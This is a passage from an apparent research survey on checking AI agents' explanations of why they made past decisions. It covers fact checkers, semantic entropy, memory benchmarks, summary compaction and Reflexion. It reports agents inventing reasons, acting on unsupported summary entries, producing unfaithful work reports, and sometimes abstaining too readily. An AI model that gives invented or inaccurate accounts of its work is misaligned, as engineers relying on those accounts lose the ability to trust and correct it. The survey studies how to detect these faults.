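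QAGS (2020) instead generates questions from a summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the two answers. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, point out that methods of this kind need a lot of computation and cover only part of a text. The questions are mostly about names and other short phrases, so they are likely to cover which database the agent chose but may never cover why it chose that one.

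An LLM can act as a judge with just an instruction and no special training. FActScore has a language model check every atomic claim separately. In simpler set-ups, the judge reads the whole text with its source and gives one verdict or score. A judge can in principle consider a reason together with the facts around it, but only if the earlier steps have left the reason intact.

### What splitting does to "because"

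Most checks of the splitting step have found it reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on questions about animal health, researchers found faults, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 passages that a model had split. Correcting the faults by hand changed the scores by only 0.006 on average.

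Liu and colleagues looked for connections that are lost when claims are extracted from long answers. Four annotators checked 451 claims extracted by SAFE, a method similar to FActScore. About 13% were incomplete, and half of these had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewellery, but the extracted claim included only the fall, not the condition. The same answer used the word "making" to express a causal link, which none of the extracted claims preserved.

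On average, each answer yielded about 24.5 claims and lost 1.24 links of time or cause. That is a small loss in an encyclopedic answer, but an account of a decision may contain only one such link, the one the reader asked for. Splitting could turn the agent's last sentence into "the shop needed multi-row transactions". If the code did use transactions, a checker could accept this claim and the score would be 1.0, even though no passage gives that need as the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues used three models to search for such losses. A single model agreed poorly with the annotators, with an average kappa of 0.33, but the three together found 85% of the missing links, with more false alarms.

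*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) acknowledges the same gap in its own method and in earlier ones, which miss errors in connections that run between sentences or that a text only implies. Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), checkers tend to accept a composite claim when the evidence supports only part of it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a compromise in which the checker verifies each atomic claim, then does so again with the full original claim as context.

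Zheng and colleagues tested whether automatic checkers can detect a text in which each fact is true but the connections between facts are false. They had GPT-4o-mini split summaries of books and television episodes into events, then rewrite the same events as a fluent text in a different order. In their example, Mike was violent before Amy left him and went out with John, but the reordered version suggests that the outing provoked the violence. Across 1,303 sources, they measured how often each checker scored the original summary higher than the reordered one. Guessing would give 50%.

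FActScore scored 50.5%, the two versions of SummaC 52% and 56%, and AlignScore 57%. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 64%, when it judged whole texts. It is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better. The methods that check sentences or claims separately have a deeper problem because they don't check the order of events. Zheng and colleagues' method does, and it beat the existing claim-level methods by over 8%.

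Splitting does help with other errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports an experiment that added more and more factual errors to answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Scores from judges given a single instruction tracked the errors less reliably than scores from methods that split the answer first. The two results are compatible because splitting isolates a wrong detail but discards the relations between details. A false reason can be an error in those relations. The agent did choose PostgreSQL, and it may well have written code with transactions a week later, but an account that mentions the code first makes the code look like the reason for the choice.

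### How accurate current checkers are

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven collections in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported, including summaries of news, interviews and meetings. Its test set has 29,320 claims, of which 6,488 are unsupported, so a program that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. The leaderboard therefore uses balanced accuracy, for which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the formula:

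balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims kept ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims caught ÷ all unsupported claims)

A program that accepts every claim scores 50% on this measure. Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, scored 77.6% in *HalluGuard*'s 2025 comparison. In November 2026 the five best systems on the leaderboard scored between 78.5% and 79.5%, so progress has been slow. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which their company sells, also scored 79.5%. It questions up to three commercial models about the parts of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson also tested the three models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

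| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Probability of support after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 79% |
| Fast model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 74% |
| Fast model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 73% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the rates that Hobbs and Hinson report, assuming that half of all claims are supported. A pass from the frontier model is about 3.9 times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one (0.797 ÷ 0.205). If only one in five of an agent's reasons has support, a pass raises the probability of support from 20% to just 49%, so an engineer who relies on that reason still has about an even chance of relying on an invention.

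Systems with similar overall scores can also make different errors. On multi-sentence summaries of news articles, the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and model A caught 21. Part of the gain came from checking each summary one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, however, the combined system accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for model A, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or required a trivial detail. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in which FaithDetector, a checker for coding agents' reports, rejected a claim that human annotators had accepted about a routine side effect of an installation command.

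The results were worse on summaries of interviews, which are closer to a team's discussions than Wikipedia is. The combined system caught 58% of the unsupported claims, and the two fast models caught 47% and 43%.

Other tests give higher figures. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human verdict on factual consistency about 91% of the time. This is plain accuracy, which can look high when one verdict is much more common. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.79. The human annotators agreed with each other less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, so a better judge might not score much higher against their labels.

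Small errors in a checker matter most when unsupported claims are rare. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which uses an automatic checker to estimate how often models add unsupported material to summaries. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of sound summaries could account for most of GPT-4.1's rate.

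None of these figures is specific to claims that give reasons. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a function for checking causal claims, but they switched it off for the benchmark. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) observe in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* that fact-checkers often reject claims for getting cause and effect wrong, but that automated methods have lacked dedicated causal reasoning. A method that is 80% accurate on claims in general may therefore be less accurate on "because" claims.

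### Why reasons are hard to score

Evidence for a reason is often scattered. An early message may contain the requirement that the shop never take money without saving the order, a log may record that the agent read about transactions, and a commit may contain the choice itself. None of the three supports the reason alone, and a search for text that resembles the claim may return only one of them. Checkers also have trouble when no text states the connection explicitly. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a classifier for causal statements in biomedical texts found 84% of the passages in which an explicit marker signalled at least one causal link, but only 50% of those in which all the links were implicit.

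Showing that a record contains no evidence for a claim requires searching all of it. A search program normally returns its best matches, however poor, and a failed search may only mean that the team used different words. The task is harder with longer sources. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 81% on sources of under 200 words and 77% on those of 800 words or more, and a software project's files can be far longer.

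This difficulty puts honest agents at a disadvantage. The answer "The record contains no reason for the decision" may be true, but no single passage entails it, so a simple checker could score it 0 out of 1. The usual method also does not treat a missing note as evidence.

Entailment checks also score a cautious inference the same as a bare assertion, so the agent gains nothing by adding "probably". If the shop's code is full of transactions but no note states the reason, a strict checker rejects the agent's reason with or without the word, and a lenient one accepts it either way.

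The checker also tests each reason on its own, without comparing it with a rival such as the copied template, so it uses only one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio. Even if a passage supports the reason, the agent may not have relied on that passage, since an agent can add a citation after writing its answer.

### A proposal for separate scores

One remedy would be to exclude "because" claims from the general score and assign each of them one of three labels instead. This proposal is untested.

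| Label | Condition | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A passage from the time of the decision gives this reason for this decision. | "The March note gives transactions as the reason." |
| Inferable | No passage states the reason, but the checker can point to evidence that would be less likely if a named rival reason were true. | "Probably because we needed transactions." |
| Unsupported | A search of the whole record finds no such passage or evidence. | "The record does not say why." |

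The splitting step would have to keep the decision, the reason and any "probably" together in one claim. The checker would then quote its evidence, choose a label, and compare the agent's wording with wording that fits the evidence. The five-claim answer would get separate results for its four facts, all supported, and its one reason, unsupported. If the code used transactions in ways that the template would not explain, the reason could be inferred, but the agent's unqualified "because" would still count as overstated. An agent that wrote "the record does not say why" would get credit if the search found nothing.

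The middle label, "inferable", would cause the most disagreement. Agreement among FaithBench's annotators fell when the researchers counted questionable cases as a separate class, and people would probably also disagree about which reasons are inferable. The requirement to name a rival reason is meant to help, because two readers who disagree can see which rival each considered. It also makes the check slower, so it may be worth doing only for the claims that answer the question. Even the label "stated" would mean only that the record supports the claim.

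### Semantic entropy

Another kind of test needs no source. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. For example, when they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one, although the instructions were identical.

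The method first samples several answers, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model then groups them by meaning and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together when the question asks for the capital of France. The last step computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

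In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. Suppose the engineer puts the PostgreSQL question to the agent ten times in separate sessions. Five answers give transactions as the reason, three say that the team already knew PostgreSQL, and two say that hosting was cheaper. The entropy is then

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

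The value ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ. A value of 1.03 is a fairly clear sign that the agent has no firm basis for its answer.

Now suppose that all ten answers give transactions as the reason. They form one cluster with p = 1, so the entropy is −ln 1 = 0. The agent may have found a March note and read it correctly each time. But if the record is empty, it may instead have repeated the most common argument for PostgreSQL. The entropy is 0 in both cases, so an invented reason passes the test if the agent gives it consistently.

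Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. They define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A reason that a model invents and repeats consistently falls outside this definition, but it is still a confabulation if the test is whether the record supports it. The method can also raise false alarms. In one of their examples, some answers gave an exact launch date and others only the year, and the clustering treated them as different meanings. An agent could be wrongly flagged for the same reason if it says "transactions" in one session and "transactions for payments" in the next, or if it mentions a different one of several genuine reasons each time.

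In the original tests, semantic entropy scored an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The comparison methods scored about 0.69 to 0.70. The models tested are now old, and the researchers withheld the passages containing the answers because otherwise the models made too few mistakes to study. The result therefore applies to recall from training, whereas an agent that explains a past decision has to read a record.

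Later tests that supply a source are less encouraging. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on four models with public weights, using five samples per question instead of the ten used by Farquhar and colleagues. AUROC was 59% to 66% on question answering, 51% to 61% on answers based on retrieved documents, and 52% to 56% on summaries. Perplexity, a simpler measure of how improbable the words of an answer are under the model, reached 62% to 74% on the retrieved documents. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct or wrong, so the exact figures may be off, but both measures were scored against the same labels.

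*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied stable errors directly. It selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the instructions slightly and collected the questions the model now got wrong. One model switched from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox" as Greenland's national animal after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. For the Mistral models, semantic entropy classed 11% to 31% of such errors as certain, depending on the version and the set of questions. In these cases, the models could give the right answer but gave a wrong one with little variation. An agent without any record of March has even less information that could lead it to depart from the usual argument.

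Errors in longer answers can also build on each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first claim in a run of unsupported claims with those that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. The model continues from text that now includes the first invention, so the next one follows naturally. An agent that has already written that the shop suffered an outage may then give that outage as the reason for choosing PostgreSQL, and repeated sampling is less likely to expose this explanation than the invented outage.

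## Tests of memory across long histories and many sessions

A checker can compare an account only with a passage it has been given. The June agent must first find the March sessions, or a stored memory of them, among everything that has happened since. Researchers measure this ability with memory benchmarks. They plant facts in a long series of conversations, give the series to a system, and ask about those facts. Because they know what the conversations contain, they can also ask about things that never came up and see whether the system abstains.

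### LongMemEval and its false-premise questions

Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, names *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) as one of the standard tests on which makers of memory products compete. To build it, the researchers had a language model write background stories about invented users and propose questions with answers. Human experts filtered and rewrote the questions, then broke each answer into one or more evidence statements. Models playing the user and the assistant produced a conversation around each statement, instructed to reveal the fact only indirectly. A user who had bought a car might ask for help with car insurance. People checked and edited these conversations, and the researchers then scattered them among unrelated ones. Each question's history runs to about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and about 1.5 million in a larger one.

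The 500 questions cover five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about dates, keeping up with facts that change, and abstaining. To test abstention, the researchers changed 30 questions of the other kinds so that they had false premises. For example, a question might ask for the name of the user's cat when the user had talked only about a dog. The right answer would be that the user never mentioned a cat. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched human experts' grades more than 97% of the time.

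In 2024, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the questions correctly with the whole history, and 87.0% when it had only the conversations that contained the evidence. Systems from 2026 score much higher. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) tested two versions of MemStrata, which Yadav's company makes, and two of a rival, Letta. The four scored 77.4%, 84.0%, 87.6% and 92.6% overall, but each answered 27 to 29 of the 30 false-premise questions correctly. *MutMem* (2026) reports similar results for another system, which answered 459 of 500 questions correctly overall (91.8%) and 28 of 30 on abstention.

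The systems clearly differ in how much they recall, but 30 questions are too few to show whether they differ in how well they abstain. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n questions, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The confidence interval for 27 correct answers out of 30 is about 74% to 97%, and for 29 correct it is 83% to 99%, so the two results are compatible with the same underlying ability. *MutMem*'s overall score has a much narrower interval, from 89% to 94%. A benchmark would need about 380 abstention questions to measure an abstention rate near 90% to within three points either way. *EvalMem* (2026) leaves LongMemEval out of its most detailed error analysis because the 30 items would give intervals at least 25 points wide.

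The false-premise questions also count for little in the total score. A system that invented an answer to all 30 but got everything else right would still score 94%, higher than any of Yadav's four systems. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from an overall score about what a product does when its memory doesn't contain the answer.

Grading adds more uncertainty. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) checked the scores of another commercial system, which got 479 questions right in one run and 475 in the next. When the same judge graded the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed. A second judge, from a different company, disagreed with the first on seven of that run's answers, five of them to false-premise questions. The two judges therefore disagreed on 17% of the false-premise questions and 0.4% of the others. It is evidently harder to judge whether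 a reply counts as an abstention than whether it contains the right fact.

An abstention can also be wrong. One question in Chanhnourack's audit was how many different doctors the user had visited. The history mentioned three, but a simple search retrieved ten other sessions, and the model replied that the record showed no doctor visits. The reply fit those ten sessions but was false for the full history. An agent that says "the record does not say why" can make the same mistake, so the engineer should ask what it searched.

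A memory system with better recall isn't necessarily more likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared how memory systems fail. Specific wrong answers, rather than abstentions, made up 93.9% of the errors in the most accurate system and 62.7% in the least accurate. The most accurate system still invented the least in total because it made fewer errors, but those errors would be harder to notice.

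### How HaluMem tests each stage

A final answer can be wrong because the system never stored the fact, stored it wrongly, failed to update it, or ignored it when answering. LongMemEval's accuracy score doesn't separate these causes. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) test each stage separately. The memory systems they examine extract short statements from conversations, store them as entries, revise them when something changes, and give the relevant ones to a model that answers questions.

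The researchers generated the lives of 20 invented users, including jobs, illnesses and changes of taste, and turned them into conversations with an assistant. They listed 14,948 memories that a system should end up with and wrote 3,467 questions. The medium version of the test has about 160,000 tokens per user, and the long version adds irrelevant conversation to reach about a million. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the sampled items correct.

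The first test compares the memories that a system extracts from a session with the reference list:

- recall = reference memories correctly extracted ÷ all reference memories
- weighted recall = Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw, where w is a memory's importance and s is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no extraction
- accuracy = total score of the extracted memories ÷ number of extracted memories
- target precision = the same calculation for only those extracted memories that match the reference list
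- F1 = 2 × recall × target precision ÷ (recall + target precision)
- false memory resistance = false suggestions ignored ÷ all false suggestions

The last measure depends on 2,648 false statements that the assistant makes about the user's past and the user does not confirm. In one example, the assistant says that Linda and Mark supported the user, and the user speaks of Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. A coding agent's memory could make the same error by storing a reason the agent once suggested for choosing PostgreSQL, even though nobody replied to the suggestion.

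The second test covers facts that change. It measures the updates that a system makes correctly, makes wrongly and misses, each as a share of the updates it should have made. The third measures correct, wrong and missing answers, each as a share of all questions. Chen and colleagues call the wrong share the hallucination rate and the missing share the omission rate. GPT-4o wrote all the answers from the retrieved memories and graded every stage.

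The table gives the main results on the medium version. Zep has no function for listing everything it extracted from a session, so the researchers couldn't run the first test on it.

| System | Recall | Accuracy of stored memories | False suggestions ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
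| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

Errors pass from one stage to the next. If a system never stored that a user's health was good, it has no entry to revise when the user reports that their health has got worse. Memobase extracted the fewest memories, missed the most updates and gave the fewest correct answers, while MemOS did best on all three. The rate of wrong updates was low, at about 1% or less for every system, only because the systems missed most updates. Of the updates Memobase made, almost one in ten was wrong (0.55 ÷ 5.75).

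Storing more also lets in more false information. MemOS kept out only 45% of the assistant's false statements, and just 29% on the long version. (Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, but they reported this weakness.) Mem0's recall fell from 43% to 3% on the long version, yet it still answered 28% of the questions correctly.

The mix of questions probably helps explain that 28%. HaluMem has 828 "memory boundary" questions, which ask about details that never came up and call for an abstention, and 769 "memory conflict" questions, which contradict something in the history and call for a correction. Both kinds were among those the systems did best on. A system that remembered nothing and always abstained would get all the boundary questions right, which make up 24% of the total. HaluMem has over 50 times as many questions of these two kinds as LongMemEval,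 but a single accuracy figure still combines good memory with correct abstention.

### Right answers without a memory behind them

HaluMem shows that systems that extract memories poorly also answer poorly, but it does not test the same models with perfect memories. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the correct memories, and they answered 78.7% to 96.3% of the questions correctly. When the models had to build and search their own memory, the average fell to 47.7% for those with public weights and 57.4% for the others. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 96.3% to 70.4%. No model captured more than a quarter of the memories that the annotators had listed, so most of the failures began while the models were building their memories.

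Tao and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers that had no support in the memories the model had retrieved. It ranged from 4.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 27.4% for the small model Qwen3-4B. These answers are counted as fully correct in an ordinary accuracy score, but they resemble the answer of a June agent that says "transactions" without a note and happens to be right.

Giving credit for unsupported correct answers can change a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 42% of the questions and scored 42.4%, below the much older GPT-4o-mini at 47.4%. But 21% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers had no support. When only supported answers count, Gemini leads 40.7% to 37.4%. DyadMem gives no credit for abstaining because the full history contains an answer to every question. But Gemini had often failed to store or find the evidence, and in those cases declining was the honest reply.

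### How a condition disappears from memory

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses questions designed to expose particular failures. An LLM judge checks the store for each memory that a question requires. If it finds no trace of the memory, it records a storage failure. If a trace survives without an essential detail, it records a summary failure. If the memory is intact but the search does not return it, that is a retrieval failure, and if the answer is wrong despite the right memory, that is a reasoning failure. The judge's error types matched human labels in 98.4% of cases on a sample of 100 questions.

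Two of the five sets of questions concern facts that hold only under a condition. In one case, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system accurately stored that Thorne builds automatons and that he charts his motivation, but it lost the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model lacked the detail that would have settled the question, and it replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker.

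A reason is easy to lose in the same way. "We use PostgreSQL because payments and stock must change together" may become "the project uses PostgreSQL", which is still true but omits the reason. When Garg and colleagues spread the condition over three separate sentences, all four memory systems compressed too much. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not generally help. Keeping every conversation word for word prevented summary failures but made it harder to find all the facts a question required when they were in different conversations.

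MemFail also includes questions about people the history never mentions, which the systems mostly handled well. But as the search returned more memories, some replies included a statement that the model did not remember the person, followed by an answer based on somebody else's habits. Such a reply contains both an abstention and an invention, which may help explain why judges disagree about these questions.

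### Missing "why" questions

Gulaya criticizes LongMemEval for testing the recall of facts stated in the conversation. A benchmark could just as easily plant a stated reason in the conversation, but few questions test recall of one. HaluMem's underlying data record what caused each change in a user's preferences, but none of its six question types asks for that cause.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) moves from personal chats to the histories of agents at work. Its questions cover what a colleague should know about a software environment's state, workflows and pitfalls, but not why somebody made a decision. ActMemEval, introduced in *ActMem* (2026), may be the closest benchmark to a test of "why", because the model has to use causal reasoning to deduce answers that the history does not state. But it tests whether an agent can use its memories to choose what to do, not whether it can report why it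 did something months ago.

Gulaya's alternative is to have the model predict how the writers of 14 autobiographies would respond in situations from parts of their books that it has not seen. By Wang's distinction, even a correct prediction would not explain the writer's choice.

### Paired histories as a test

A benchmark for reasons could use pairs of histories that differ only in whether they include the reason for a decision, though this design is untested. In the first history, a team says in March that it is choosing PostgreSQL because orders and stock must change together. The second contains the same choice and the same later work, but researchers have removed the reason. They then ask the model why the team chose PostgreSQL. The model should give the stated reason when it has the first history and abstain when it has the second.

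Each pair keeps the question the same and changes only the record. Existing benchmarks test recall and abstention on different questions, some of which may be easier than others. Deleting evidence can also test what an answer causally depends on, but this benchmark uses it to measure whether the system detects that a reason is missing.

| Answer when the reason is present | Answer when it is absent | Likely explanation |
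|---|---|---|
| The planted reason | Abstention | The system relies on the record. |
| The planted reason | The same reason | The system may be guessing both times. |
| The planted reason | A different reason | The system reads a reason if there is one and otherwise invents one. |
| Abstention | Abstention | The system lost the reason or abstains too readily. |

A system should get credit for a pair only if it answers both halves correctly. Evaluators should also report separate scores for recall and abstention, because a system that always abstains and one that always guesses would both fail but need different fixes.

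The results would also show how strongly an answer indicates that the record contains the reason given. Suppose a system gives transactions as the reason in 90 of 100 histories that contain that reason and in 60 of 100 that do not. The answer is then only 1.5 times as likely when the record contains the reason as when it does not, so an engineer who started at even odds could raise the probability that the record contains it to just 0.60. For a system with the same 90% recall that gave the reason in only 3 of the 100 reduced histories, the ratio would be 30 and the probability would rise to 0.97.

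Some planted reasons should be unusual, such as the copied template, so that a system that repeats the popular argument for PostgreSQL fails even when the history contains the planted reason. Researchers could also add a third history, in which they delete the statement but leave code that uses transactions throughout. The best answer there would be "probably because of transactions", and declining to answer would be overcautious. Several people should judge each of these items before it is used for scoring, since they may disagree about how strong the remaining evidence is.

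Removing a reason completely takes care, because the team may repeat it in April, or a later message may give it away by mentioning "the payments problem." People who have not seen the original history should read the reduced one and say whether they can still work out the reason.

Scoring needs similar care. *RENDER* (2026) reports that searching for the marker "ABSTAIN" anywhere in a reply, rather than only at the start, changed the classification of 1 to 30 items per condition. *LongMemEval-V2* gives no credit for a bare "unknown", and its judge checks whether the answer explains what is wrong with the question. That rule suits a question such as "Why did we leave MongoDB after the outage?" if there was no outage. It would be unfair if the choice was real and only its reason is missing, because "the reason is not recorded" is then a complete answer.

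### Summaries that an agent writes for itself

In these benchmarks, researchers decide what the history contains, but a working agent often writes part of its own record, most often during compaction, when a model summarizes the earlier history. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use to request these summaries. Eighteen included a request for the decisions made so far, but only nine of those also included a request for the rationale. In the other 20 systems, a reason for choosing PostgreSQL would survive compaction only if the summarizing model included it without being asked. Some projects keep reasons in separate files, but this helps only if someone records them before compaction.

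Min and Chen then examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an agent system that had been carrying out tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. A judge model checked whether each of the 26,881 entries contained information from the environment's outputs or the previous summary. It found none in 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open tasks and 86.1% of pending user requests.

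These figures overstate the amount of invention because the judge was strict and the user's instruction did not count as a source. A summary that accurately repeated a request could be marked as unsupported. Open tasks are also plans, which tool outputs would not be expected to contain. The figure for decisions is more relevant to the June question, but it too may include choices the agent made in its own reasoning.

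Some unsupported entries did cause harm. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen had language models trace 35 failed runs under written rules. In 29 of them, the run failed through an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Twenty-two of those entries had no support in the environment's outputs, three contradicted those outputs, and four were supported. One kind of task accounted for nine of the failures, so the runs are not independent evidence.

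The proposed remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, removes summary entries that lack a source. At each compaction, a program splits the new summary into entries and retrieves passages from the tool outputs that might support them. The judge then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

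Min and Chen tested the filter with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Filtered summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
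| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The filter helped in all four settings, but in three of them the agent still did better with its full history. Average success across single attempts rose in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth.

However, entries supported by a source were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). The filter seems to work by removing instructions that the agent would otherwise follow too literally, while the agent can still see the original request and use it to correct itself.

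The filter has two drawbacks for explaining past decisions. It may delete a genuine reason that existed only in the agent's reasoning, because no tool output supports it. The filter kept 84% to 93% of the entries about decisions, but Min and Chen did not report separately on reasons. It also counts the previous summary as a source, so if an invented reason gets through once, later copies of it look supported. A filter meant to preserve explanations would have to trace each reason back to the original exchange and treat the agent's own reasoning from the time as a source, labelled as such.

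Checking summaries against what an agent does next can miss the reasons for past decisions. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue with its full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for those next few steps. This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web research. About 90% of the compaction failures in these tasks were omissions, which a check for unsupported entries cannot catch. But an agent can go on writing database code without a record of why the team chose PostgreSQL. If its next steps don't use that reason, the judge has no basis for restoring it.

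Summaries can also make an agent lose track of some of what it has already done. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from the same point with either the full recent history or a new summary of it. Agents given the summary made more blocked or failed calls from the first action onwards, and from the second they also repeated more of their earlier calls. Someone reading the log later might look for a deliberate reason for a repeated call when the agent had lost track of the first one.

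### False lessons stored as memory

Agents can also reuse their own explanations of past failures. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the reflection becomes part of its context when it tries again. The agent then treats this account of its past decisions as evidence.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied logs of Reflexion agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. Of 134 environments, 50 had required at least one reflection. The researchers measured how often the reflections repeated each other:

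repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ (all reflections − 1)

They called a memory "frozen" when this rate was at least 0.5, which happened in 16 of the 50 environments. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 named the object the task was about. In the most striking case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent kept following its own false account even though the correct instruction appeared at the start of every attempt.

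Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 environments without any memory. Two that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections now took one each. This is direct evidence that false memories can do harm, but it comes from only two cases. The other 14 remained unsolved within ten attempts, so bad reflections were not the only obstacle.

The researchers next replaced open-ended diagnosis with facts that a program extracted from the log. It listed actions to which the environment had replied "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent had repeated. With this list in the prompt, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 environments, one more than it had without memory. (The paper counts none as solved in the original runs, yet lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each, so the runs without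 memory are the safer comparison.)

The rise from 0% to 86% probably exaggerates how much the agent's understanding improved. The new prompt restated the task and included an instruction to name the exact objects, so the model could pass by copying a word. Dixit and colleagues also define confabulation narrowly, counting a reflection as confabulated if it omits the target object. A reflection can include the object and still give a false reason for the failure, while one that omits it, such as "I should have opened the cupboard first", may be right. GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections under the original method but solved only two environments. The more basic mistake of forgetting the task may therefore be largely a problem of older models, but this measure doesn't test whether reflections diagnose failures correctly.

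The 14 reflections about the tomato also show how repetition can make an explanation look confirmed. An engineer who finds 14 notes giving the same reason may count them as 14 pieces of evidence. If the agent read the earlier notes before writing each new one, the later notes add little evidence, and the likelihood ratio for all 14 may be hardly greater than for one. Dates and links to the original tool outputs would let the engineer see which notes rest on a new observation and which only repeat an old explanation.

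## Recovering documented reasons from software and medical records

Software teams and doctors were recording their decisions long before anyone used AI agents. Researchers have used language models to search these records for people's reasons, and experts have compared the results with the same documents. Unlike the designers of a memory benchmark, these researchers cannot control which reasons the records contain. Many decisions have no recorded reason, so the studies also give some evidence of what a model does when the reason is missing.

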